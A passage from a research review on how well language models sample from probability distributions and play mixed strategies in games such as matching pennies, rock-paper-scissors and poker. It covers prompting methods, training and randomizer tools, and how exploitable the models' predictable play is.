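A model may also balance its answers within one reply. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked for a "1" with probability p and a "0" otherwise, and then for several such answers at once. The second answer seemed to compensate for the first, as if the model were matching the proportion across the whole reply. Yang and Zhang considered generating many answers and keeping only the last, or shuffling them and keeping one, but concluded that neither was likely to be an efficient way to get a single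 good draw. A poker player needs such a draw because each decision takes one action.

The way a test collects its answers can determine the result. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions. The models produced 1,000 numbers in a single response in one condition, and each number in response to a separate request in the other. According to a later paper on a repair method, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution when the requests were separate. Models generally did better when they gave all the numbers in a single response.

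*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable. It calls sampling a surprising strength of larger models, whose samples sometimes matched the target distribution more closely than those of a true random sampler. But too close a match can be a sign that the samples aren't random. In 100 fair coin flips, the number of heads misses 50 by about four on average and equals 50 only 8% of the time. A model that produced exactly 50 heads in every batch of 100 would have no error, but its flips would clearly not be independent, and anyone who kept count could predict the last answers in each batch.

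### Whether post-training narrows the choice

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer or that software can verify. Post-training mostly rewards good single answers, so it could make a model less likely to spread its choices across several options.

Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families. The average error rose with instruction tuning, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were not reliable either, and all three failed both unequal five-option targets. On a simple 70/30 choice, however, the instruction-tuned Llama did better than its base model, with an error of 0.02 against 0.15.

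Gu and colleagues found a similar difference by reading the probabilities directly. When they asked for a random digit with written reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits, while its base version gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%.

These comparisons are correlational. A base model and its released successor differ in training data, training methods and total amount of training, any of which could have narrowed the choices. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at OLMo-2, whose developers published the model after each stage of training. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Because each stage added to the training before it, the rise might reflect the amount of training rather than its kind. A coding version of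 Qwen2.5 is evidence against that explanation. Its developers trained the base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, and its error was 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20.

Post-training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the closest thing to a causal test, Jang and colleagues added different amounts of this change to the base model and kept the prompt fixed. For Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern with the change from its first stage of post-training. The change in weights therefore causes the narrowing in these two models. But it contains everything that the training taught, so the test cannot separate the effect of instruction-following from that of, say, a habit of giving short answers. To separate them, researchers would have to train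 the same base model several times and vary one ingredient at a time.

### Making a random number from a string

Gu and colleagues found that frontier models can convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a draw from a stated distribution. The models mainly lack a random number to start from. Misaki and Akiba of Sakana AI devised a prompt, String Seed of Thought, that has the model create its own source of randomness. The model first writes a random-looking string of characters, then computes a choice from it in its written reasoning, and finally gives its answer.

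The prompt leaves the calculation to the model, and DeepSeek-R1 mostly used two methods. The simpler one adds up the characters' ASCII codes, the standard numbers for each character, and takes the remainder after a division. Suppose a model should bluff one time in three, so it bluffs on a remainder of 0 and checks on 1 or 2. If it writes the string k7Qz, the codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122. They add up to 365, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the model checks. If the last character had been x, with code 120, the sum would have been 363 and the model would have bluffed. The other method, a rolling hash, multiplies each code by a different power of some number before adding, so the order of the characters also matters. DeepSeek-R1 often used it when the probabilities were unequal.

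The method takes its randomness from a step where the model's output varies more. A model may give the word "check" a 99% probability, but when it writes a meaningless string, many characters could plausibly come next. The sum combines the uncertainty from all the characters in the string.

Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on the error of the sum method. Let M be the number of possible remainders. For each character i, let d_i be the total variation distance between the remainder of its code and a uniform choice among the M remainders. If the model chooses its n characters independently, the distance of the final remainder from uniform is at most

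½ × √(M − 1) × (2d_1) × (2d_2) × … × (2d_n)

plus a term for chance variation, which shrinks as the number of trials grows. The product becomes small for a long string if d is below one half for most of the characters. With three remainders and d = 0.3 throughout, the limit is about 0.09 for four characters and 0.0002 for sixteen. Real models do not choose characters independently. A second theorem allows each character to depend on the earlier ones, as long as every character always keeps some minimum chance of coming next and the model picks its formula at random from a suitable family.

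In the main tests, five models answered in ten batches of 100. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the requested and actual rates when the prompt asked for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. Under both prompts, the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

| Source of the choice | Ordinary prompt | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 |
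| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini-high | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| Random number program | 4.0 | – |

A gap of 30 points means the model always answered tails, as GPT-4o did in all ten batches. With the string, the two models that write the longest reasoning had gaps close to that of the random number program, whose gap comes only from chance variation in batches of 100.

On a fair coin, QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the string than without it. Of 1,000 strings that the model wrote, 947 began with the digit 7. In 50 responses, the model chose heads or tails from the first character alone. Forty-five of those strings began with a 7, and 43 of the 45 led to tails. Without these cases, the results were close to ideal.

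Longer strings reduce the error only up to a point. When DeepSeek-R1 chose among nine options, the error fell from 0.45 with 8 characters to 0.14 with 24, then rose to 0.26 when Misaki and Akiba asked for 128. They attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes. Small models struggle with the calculation at any length, and Qwen3-1.7B became much worse at simulating a fair coin.

Misaki and Akiba also tested DeepSeek-R1 at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Only the programs had access to earlier moves. With the string method, the model averaged a score near zero over matches of 100 games, as equilibrium play would. It did worse with a prompt that also recommended equilibrium play but did not mention a string. The near-zero score is better evidence of unpredictability than a count of heads and tails, because the opponents searched for patterns.

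The method still relies on the sampler for randomness, so it would not vary a model's answers to an identical prompt at temperature 0. Kingston and colleagues used that setting for their main games.

### Comparing two strings

If a model's random strings are biased, a choice based on one of them can be biased too. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for random 16-character strings drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 in 1,000 strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94, but not equally often. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly started its strings with the same eight characters.

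In Dual-Seed Comparison, the model writes two strings and shuffles the characters within each. It then compares the strings one position at a time, writing 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shuffled strings are t5#K and R8#d. Their codes are 116, 53, 35, 75 and 82, 56, 35, 100, so the comparisons give 1, 0, 0, 0. The binary number 1000 is 8, and four binary digits have 16 possible values, so the model divides 8 by 16 to get 0.5. A player who should bluff one time in three could bluff whenever the result is below one third, and so would check here. Strings of 16 characters give 65,536 possible results, enough for almost any bluffing rate.

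The comparison cancels a preference for particular characters because both strings share it. If the model loves the character #, then # is as likely to turn up in the first string as in the second. When the two characters are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, and only ties spoil the balance, since a tie always counts as 0. If g is the chance of a tie, the chance of a 1 is

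P(1) = (1 − g) / 2

If all 95 characters are equally likely, g is 1/95 and the chance of a 1 is 49.5%. Even if a model used only 29 characters, equally often, 48.3% of comparisons would produce a 1.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions, such as a uniform choice between 0 and 1. They measured the largest gap, across all values, between the share of answers below a value and the correct share. Using two strings gave the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the uniform distribution, the gap was 0.72 when the model just named a number, 0.24 with one string and 0.14 with two. A version of the method without the shuffle also worked for a discrete choice. When Qwen3.5-9B had to spread the correct answers of multiple-choice questions evenly over four positions, it put 64% of them at C without a string, 38% with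 one string and about 25% with two.

The comparison may disadvantage the older method. Guo and colleagues fixed its strings at 16 characters, although Misaki and Akiba had found that DeepSeek-R1 did considerably better with 24. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the single-string method was meant for discrete choices, not continuous ones.

Two strings from the same model are not really independent, which limits the repair. In a further test, a program did all the comparisons and arithmetic, so that only the strings themselves could cause errors. With Claude Opus 4.6 and the uniform distribution, the gap was 0.34 for the original strings, 0.14 after the model had shuffled them and 0.06 for strings from a random number program. MiniMax-M2.5 got the full set of comparisons right in at most 24% of trials, but for most distributions these errors hardly changed the spread of its final answers.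 A miscalculated result can still be unpredictable, though a reader of the transcript can no longer check that the action followed from the strings. Guo and colleagues warn that someone who knew enough about the prompt or the system could predict the strings, and they advise against using the method where money is directly at stake.

### Training a model to sample

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, changed the models instead of the prompt. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named mathematical distribution. In one of the two forms of training they compared, called hard-target, a program draws many numbers from the distribution for the same prompt, and the model learns to reproduce them.

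The soft-target form trains the model towards the right probability for every possible next token. Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and that each digit is a token. The first digit should then be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 40% and 2 with probability 60%.

The researchers tested the models on 12 kinds of distribution kept out of the training, including the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a weighted coin. Both forms of training cut the typical error by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to open requests such as "name a city". Results were less consistent when the models had to spread correct answers evenly over four positions. GPT-OSS-20B's error fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with soft targets, but Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 0.07 to 0.19. Soft-target training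 also made seven of the models more likely to write questions that the software could not read.

The training substantially lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and 8 of the 12 models had their best overall score on a group of general tests before the training. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that the models learned to give short answers without reasoning because the training examples contained no reasoning. They note that a random number program is exact and takes less compute when the distribution is already written down. They think training is more useful when the distribution is only implicit and nobody can list all the valid answers.

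These results show that training can improve how language models sample, but not that the trained models would bluff better. The training used direct numerical answers, while a poker player usually reasons first and may settle on an action while reasoning.

### What the tests leave open about bluffing

A test that supplies the probabilities cannot show whether a model could work them out itself. A model that followed a 30% instruction perfectly might still make strategic errors, such as betting the queen in Kuhn poker or bluffing at the same rate for every bet size. Failing the coin test also doesn't explain a low bluffing rate, because a model that fails it may also not understand why players bluff. The tests don't measure willingness to bluff either, since answering "heads" doesn't misrepresent anything.

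The size of the error may not be the same in poker either. Most of these tests used an identical prompt every time, whereas in full-deck poker the changing cards can produce some of the variation in a model's actions. A model's written reasoning about an opponent or the size of the pot may vary more than its reasoning about a coin, or it may lead to the same action even more consistently.

The tests do let researchers predict how a model would bluff if it selected the right probabilities and then always took the likelier action. In the three-round hand that Ferguson and Ferguson solve, the right bluffing rate is above one half in the first two rounds and below it in the third, so the model would bluff every time in the first two rounds and give up every time in the third. Researchers would conclude that it was reckless if they counted only first-round bluffs, or that it never bluffs if they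 counted only last-round ones. A model that deliberately chose to bluff early and stop before the last bet would produce the same record, and researchers could not use a coin test to distinguish the two.

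## Simple games with and without a randomizer

A coin test gives the model the probabilities, but in a game the model has to work them out. In matching pennies, a version of the coin-guessing game, each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, players choose each action with equal probability, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Neither game has hidden cards or false claims, so researchers can study how a model selects and carries out a mixed strategy separately from the other parts of bluffing.

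### Stating the equilibrium and playing it

Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, asked the open-weight model Mistral v0.3 for the equilibrium of matching pennies. It correctly answered that each player chooses heads and tails with equal probability. Over 1,000 runs, it then played heads 77.9% of the time, and 81.6% when told to play the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the model never chose paper under the ordinary prompt, and it chose scissors 74.6% of the time when told to play the equilibrium.

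Silva then asked the model to make its choice in Python code. For matching pennies, it wrote a short program that picks heads or tails with equal probability, which is the equilibrium strategy. Silva next changed the payoffs so that the other player won 7 points instead of 1 when both coins showed heads. The model should now show heads only one time in five, but it again wrote a program with equal probabilities. It made the same mistake in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a double stake on one pairing, where it should play scissors half of the time and the other two actions a quarter each. Running code solved the problem of randomizing, but the model still chose the wrong probabilities in both modified games. Silva shows only one program per game, so we can't tell how often the model would make this mistake.

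Many other models can also state an equilibrium but fail to play it. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, had 20 models reason about the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose an action, 100 times each in separate conversations. All 20 correctly gave a probability of one third for each action. The total variation distance between their choices and equal play ranged from 0.11 for GPT-4-turbo to 0.67 for Qwen-2.5-Max, which made the same choice every time. A perfect randomizer would average about 0.06 over 100 rounds.

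Most of the models favoured rock, although "paper" was more common than "rock" in all the text collections the researchers checked. The order in which the prompt listed the actions also mattered. GPT-4o chose rock in 43% of 1,000 rounds when the order was rock, paper, scissors, and in 92% when it was scissors, rock, paper. GPT-4.5 often chose the action that beats the first one in the list, apparently because it treated the first one as the opponent's likely move. Four models still favoured particular positions in the list when Guo and colleagues replaced the action names with meaningless strings of letters. Larger models were not reliably better. Averaged over all six orders, the error was 0.17 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and 0.47 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

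### Predictability from one round to the next

A player can use each action equally often and still be easy to beat if its next move is predictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) therefore measured predictability directly. Each model played against a program that could read the model's probabilities for its next move and choose the best reply to the most likely one. The models saw the earlier rounds of each game.

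The researchers compared the base version of Llama-3.1 with four post-trained versions over 500 games of ten rounds. A uniformly random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. In a hide-and-seek game, where a random hider would escape about 86% of the time, the base model escaped 76% of the time and Meta's post-trained version 31%. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. These results fit the findings of Jang and colleagues on post-training and sampling. However, the program had a power that no real opponent has, so the results measure how predictable the models were but are weak evidence of how quickly a rival could discover the pattern from the moves alone.

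Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of models playing badly despite choosing each option at the right rate. They had four open-weight models play matching pennies against copies of themselves for 50 rounds, with a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium. The three larger models came close to those rates by alternating between heads and tails. At temperature 0, two copies of Llama-3-70B each showed heads exactly half the time, but they alternated in step, so the player who wanted the coins to match won all 50 rounds. The loser could have won any round after the first by repeating its previous choice, but it never did.

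### Choosing whether to randomize

A model that cannot produce random choices might still recognise when it needs them. Yang (2025) tested this with a racing game in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players secretly choose a horse they have not yet used. The faster horse wins a point, and a tie splits the point. Before every choice, the harness drew one of the player's remaining horses at random and suggested it to the model, which could accept it or pick another.

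Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. If a player does this, each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to meet any of the player's horses, so the opponent's order doesn't affect their expected points. If the player instead uses a fixed order, an opponent who knows it can run their slowest horse against the player's fastest and win the other six races with horses one step faster.

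Yang's measure compares two explanations of a model's choices, one in which the model tends to accept the suggestion and one in which the model ignores it. With seven horses left, accepting the suggestion is 4.6 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, and any other choice is 0.4 times as likely. The measure sums the logarithms of these ratios over the tournament. It cannot detect randomization by a model that ignores the suggestion and uses its own method.

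The two weakest of the five models seldom followed the suggestions under any prompt. One of them, Doubao-1.5-pro, kept sending out its fastest horse early. The stronger models followed the suggestions much more often when the prompt said that uniform random choice was the equilibrium. Without that hint, o4-mini guessed that random play might be the equilibrium, but later suspected that the best strategy was more complicated. Because the hint told the models which strategy to select, their success with it partly reflects how well they follow advice.

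Stronger models also randomized less against weaker opponents, whose habits they could exploit, than against each other. Declining a random suggestion may therefore be good play, just as it is good play in poker to stop bluffing against someone who calls too often. Yang ran only ten tournaments for each pair of models, so these comparisons are rough.

### A preference triggered by words

A model might also work out the equilibrium action but not take it because some other tendency overrides the result. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for such a mechanism, mainly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B nearly always defected.

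The researchers then examined which action Llama-3-8B favoured at each layer. Defection was more likely for about three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% in the final output. By fixing the strength of one internal signal, the researchers could move that final probability from 0% to 93%.

The effect depended on the names of the actions. When the prompt called them "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time, and the late swing in Llama-3-8B disappeared. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models depart from equilibrium play because a circuit triggered by words suppresses it, rather than because they lack competence.

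That conclusion doesn't extend to mixed strategies. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires no randomness, and adjusting the same signal did not reliably control choices in matching pennies. The researchers also generated 12 games with neutral labels whose only equilibrium is mixed, and no model came close to that equilibrium in any of them. The Prisoner's Dilemma finding is more relevant to willingness to bluff. Models might be more reluctant to bluff when a harness labels the action "lie" rather than "bet", although this study did not test those words.

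### A game that separates the errors

Foster's experiment is the most detailed. It combines a game in which the model must choose its own probabilities with a separate task that states the probabilities. Foster ran both with and without a randomizer, on three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three models accessed through their companies' commercial services (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

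The game is a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell of the table gives Row's prize and then Column's, in multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. The prizes were hypothetical.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

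Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top, and q the probability that Column plays Left. Column earns 2 − p on average from Left and 1 + p from Right, and these are equal when p is one half. Row earns kq + 1 − q on average from Top and 2 − q from Bottom, and these are equal when q is 1/k. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time for every k, while Column plays Left 50% of the time when k is 2, 25% when k is 4 and 12.5% when k is 8.

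A larger prize for Row should therefore change only what Column does, by the same Indifference Principle that sets bluffing rates in poker. A Row player who chooses Top more often as k rises has made an error of selection, because it is responding to its own prize instead of making itself unpredictable.

The prompt described a single decision against "another participant" and did not mention randomizing or tell the model to maximize its earnings. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, with three pairs of letters as names for the actions. Across the versions, each letter stood for each action equally often and came first in the list equally often. Every decision in the game took place in a new conversation. The open-weight models gave 40 valid replies to each version and the commercial models 10.

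### Play without a randomizer

All six models responded strongly to their own prize. When they reasoned in writing and k was 8, they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with half of the time in equilibrium. Human subjects in an earlier experiment had done much the same.

At k = 2, the models almost always chose whichever action was listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its Row replies and Qwen in 1,432, and the other models were almost as consistent. Foster's counterbalancing put Top first in half of the prompt versions, so each model chose Top in about half of its Row replies, which made the models seem to be doing far better. An opponent who saw the same prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

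Nemotron shows the same problem when playing Column, where it chose the first action in the list in 95.5% of replies. Its pooled rate for Left was 47% at both k = 4 and k = 8. Nemotron hardly randomized at all, but someone who looked only at the pooled rate might conclude that it randomized well at the wrong rate.

Gemma and Haiku also came close to the equilibrium rate as Column, but for a different reason. At k = 8, where the target was 12.5%, Gemma chose Left in 14.7% of replies and Haiku in 16.7%. At k = 4, the target was 25%, but their rates were only 16.2% and 19.4%. A test at k = 8 alone would have made both look nearly correct. Unlike the even splits at k = 2, these rates reflected variation between replies to the same prompt, because the models sometimes reasoned their way to one action and sometimes to the other.

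Foster read 68 replies from four of the models to see how this happened. All 16 sampled replies from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku worked out an equilibrium mix, though a few of Haiku's were wrong or incomplete, and then gave reasons for choosing one action. Column replies that chose Right often did so because it had the larger equilibrium probability. Those that chose Left described both actions as earning the model the same amount, or otherwise treated the choice as a tie, and broke the tie by comparing the two players' combined earnings. These replies treated indifference as leaving the model free to choose on other grounds, although in equilibrium indifference is what allows a player to mix.

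Gemini made a different error. As Row, it predicted in most sampled replies that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted in every sampled reply that Row would go for the large prize, so it chose Right. Row should play Bottom against such a Column player, so Gemini's reasoning in the two roles was inconsistent. Gemini did not play the equilibrium even though it appeared to be familiar with the game. At k = 4 and a base prize of $100, 42% of its Row replies named Goeree or Holt, the economists whose earlier experiment used this design.

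Foster chose the categories after looking at the replies, and the commercial providers supply only summaries of their models' reasoning. The written arguments also may not have determined the choices. They still show that the problem in these replies was not a failure to mention the equilibrium.

Changing the temperature did not generally help. With written reasoning off, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 moved Gemma's rate for Left at k = 8 from 28.1% to 31.7%, closer to an even split but further from the 12.5% target.

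### Stated probabilities and choice histories

In the separate task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The nine probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. With reasoning, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

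Foster compared answers with and without written reasoning for the three open-weight models. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points, barely changed Gemma's, and reduced Nemotron's from 29.8 to 18.7 points. Without reasoning, Nemotron had favoured the letter named in the instruction whatever its probability. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly when the probabilities were equal, would have an average error of 15.4 points. Most of the error with reasoning therefore came from the habit of choosing the likelier letter, and much of the rest came from favouring one letter when the two were equally likely.

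Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with its earlier choices in the prompt. At equal probabilities, most models alternated, as the previous section described. At unequal probabilities, Gemma and Qwen kept their counts close to the stated proportions. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent choices would give exactly three in only about 12 of 48 sequences, because the count would vary between sequences.

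If a player filled such a quota when bluffing, anyone who kept count could predict its choices more easily towards the end of each sequence. Gemma and Qwen also almost never started a sequence with the less likely letter. The other four models chose the likelier letter almost every time, even when they could see their histories.

### The effect of the randomizer

In the next condition, the models could ask for up to four random numbers between 0 and 1 per decision. The tool returned only the number. The model had to decide whether to ask for one, how to turn it into a choice, and whether to follow the result.

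When the prompt stated the probabilities, the tool almost eliminated the error. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, from the nine targets. The last column gives the error that perfect implementation would produce by chance with the same number of decisions.

| Model | Without randomizer | With randomizer | Chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 2.5 |
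| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

Four models asked for a number in every decision, and the other two did so in more than 99% of them. Every choice made after a draw, except 8 of Qwen's, fitted a threshold rule that gives the right probability. String Seed of Thought had improved results by having models generate their own randomness, but here the numbers came from outside and the models only had to compare them with a threshold. The condition also added a paragraph about the tool and another turn of conversation, which may account for some of the change. However, it is hard to see how the extra text alone could have brought all six models this close to their targets.

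Results in the game were uneven because the models had to decide for themselves whether they needed the tool. At k = 2, all six used it in at least 96% of decisions. At k = 4 and k = 8, where Row's own prizes were a reason to favour Top, several used it much less. The next table shows how often each model asked for a number at those two values of k, and its average distance from equilibrium over all six combinations of role and k.

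| Model | Use of randomizer at k = 4 and 8 | Error without it (points) | Error with it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 18.5 | 19.1 |

Only Haiku came about as close to equilibrium as chance would allow. Gemma seems to have used the tool to break ties. It called the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where it had previously picked the first action in the list, but it still chose Top nearly every time when its own prize was larger.

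Nemotron used the tool in nearly every decision and came within three percentage points of the correct rate as Row. As Column, however, it chose Left 33.0% of the time at k = 4 and 30.6% at k = 8, where the targets were 25% and 12.5%. Most of its remaining error probably came from choosing the wrong probabilities, since it followed stated probabilities accurately with the same tool.

These comparisons do not show what would have happened if a model had been required to use the tool. Each model chose when to use it, and the decisions in which it did may have differed in other ways from those in which it didn't.

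### What an informed opponent could still gain

To estimate how far an opponent could exploit the models, Foster split the replies to each prompt into two random halves. Foster used one half to find the opponent's best fixed action and the other to measure how much that action earned, so an opponent could not profit from a chance pattern that appeared in only one half.

Without the randomizer, the opponent earned 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. With the randomizer, it earned 3.9% more against Qwen, 6.6% more against Gemini, 11.1% more against Gemma and 13.7% more against Nemotron. Neither the estimate for Haiku (−1.5%) nor the one for Luna (3.7%) was statistically distinguishable from zero.

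Luna's estimate is almost equal to Qwen's, but it rests on a quarter as many replies, so its range of uncertainty is much wider, from a loss of 1.9% to a gain of 9.3%. The wider range does not make Luna safer than Qwen. Foster also chose this analysis after reading replies.

Gemma's results show why a pooled rate and exploitability can move in opposite directions. With the randomizer, its average distance from equilibrium rose slightly, but the opponent's gain fell from 24.1% to 11.1%. The improvement came largely at k = 2. Gemma had already appeared to play each action half of the time there because the prompts were counterbalanced, but the randomizer made its choices unpredictable to an opponent who knew the prompt.

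An opponent who exploits the model can increase both players' winnings, because their prizes do not add up to a fixed amount. At k = 8, Nemotron plays Left more often than it would at equilibrium, and an opponent could exploit this by always playing Top. The opponent would then earn about 3.14 times the base prize on average, compared with 1.88 at equilibrium. Nemotron would also earn more, about 1.69 times the base prize instead of 1.5, because it still plays Right most of the time and Right does well against Top. This case accounts for most of the 13.7% figure.

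By contrast, if Gemma always plays Top as Row at k = 8 and the opponent always responds with Right, Gemma earns only the base prize instead of 1.88 times that amount. In two-player poker, anything one player wins beyond the equilibrium amount comes from the other player, so the gains of 4% to 14% do not translate directly into the chips that a predictable bluffer would lose.

### From matching pennies to poker

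The sampled replies suggest one way a model could understand bluffing but never bluff. With a worthless hand in the one-bet game of Ferguson and Ferguson, bluffing and checking are worth the same. If a model breaks that tie the same way on every hand, even a slight preference determines its whole bluffing rate. It might always check because checking seems more cautious or honest and, by its own estimate, bluffing would gain nothing extra. An observer could easily mistake the resulting bluffing rate of zero for a firm refusal to deceive.

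The response to Row's prize also has a counterpart in poker. Suppose the harness gave the bettor in the one-bet game an extra chip for every bluff that makes the caller fold. The caller's payoffs have not changed, so the bettor should still bluff with half of the worthless hands. The caller should now call two bets in three rather than one in two. A model that behaved like Foster's Row players would bluff every time. It would look eager to deceive, even though the model had made the same error in a game where neither action deceives anyone.

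A randomizer would not necessarily correct either error. A model that rates two actions as equal may use the randomizer, as all six did at k = 2, but one that rates bluffing as the better action has no obvious reason to. If a model's bluffing rate stays at 100% with the randomizer available, the researcher needs to know whether it drew any numbers. If it did not, the rate reflects a decision not to randomize, which might be a misunderstanding or, against a weak opponent, a sound judgement.

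Hidden cards could change these results in either direction. Row makes one choice, while a poker player needs different rates for different hands and bet sizes, and must consider what a bet suggests about the bettor's hand. But varied cards can supply some of the unpredictability that models lack in matching pennies.

Foster's opponents did not learn, either. The prompt said that the players would not meet again, and Foster calculated the opponent's best response after collecting the replies. The choice histories appeared only in the task without an opponent, so the quotas may not occur when a model is trying to beat someone. The repeated games of West and Potts and of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos show predictable play over several rounds. However, West and Potts gave their opponent direct access to the model's probabilities, and the identical models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study failed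 to exploit each other's alternation.

Without the randomizer, two separate replies to the same Row prompt gave the same action at least 90% of the time for every model and value of k, except for Gemini at k = 4. An opponent who had seen one such decision could therefore predict the next with about that accuracy. Learning the pattern would take longer in poker, because the cards and betting history would usually differ from hand to hand and the opponent would often not see the cards. None of these experiments measured how much longer it would take, or whether a model would change its play in response to an opponent who had learned the pattern.

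## Scores based on winnings

Many poker tests score a model by how much it wins. Whether poor randomizing affects that score depends on the opponent. In the one-bet game, never bluffing costs a player nothing against a caller who stays at equilibrium, but it costs them a third of their earnings against a caller who has noticed the habit.

### A fixed opponent near equilibrium

Provost and colleagues tested language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two hidden cards, up to five shared cards appear face up, and a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponent. The models had no tools, so they had no randomizer. The prompt described only the current hand, and the model replied with an action and a sentence or two of reasoning.

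The table gives some of the results from March 2026, adjusted for luck, with three simple programs for comparison. The margins are one standard deviation of the score.

| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
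| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Program that always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Program that acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| Program that always bets everything | −380.6 | 2.2 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a program that folds every hand. GPT-5.3 lost far less, whereas a strong professional typically wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. The margins of error for the top three models overlap, so their order could be due to chance.

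The random program chooses among the legal actions with equal probability. It randomizes perfectly, but it finished second from last because equal probabilities are a poor strategy.

Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker-training software built around the same program. The company benefits if its program looks far stronger than any language model, and the company itself claims that the program is almost impossible to exploit.

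### Correcting for luck

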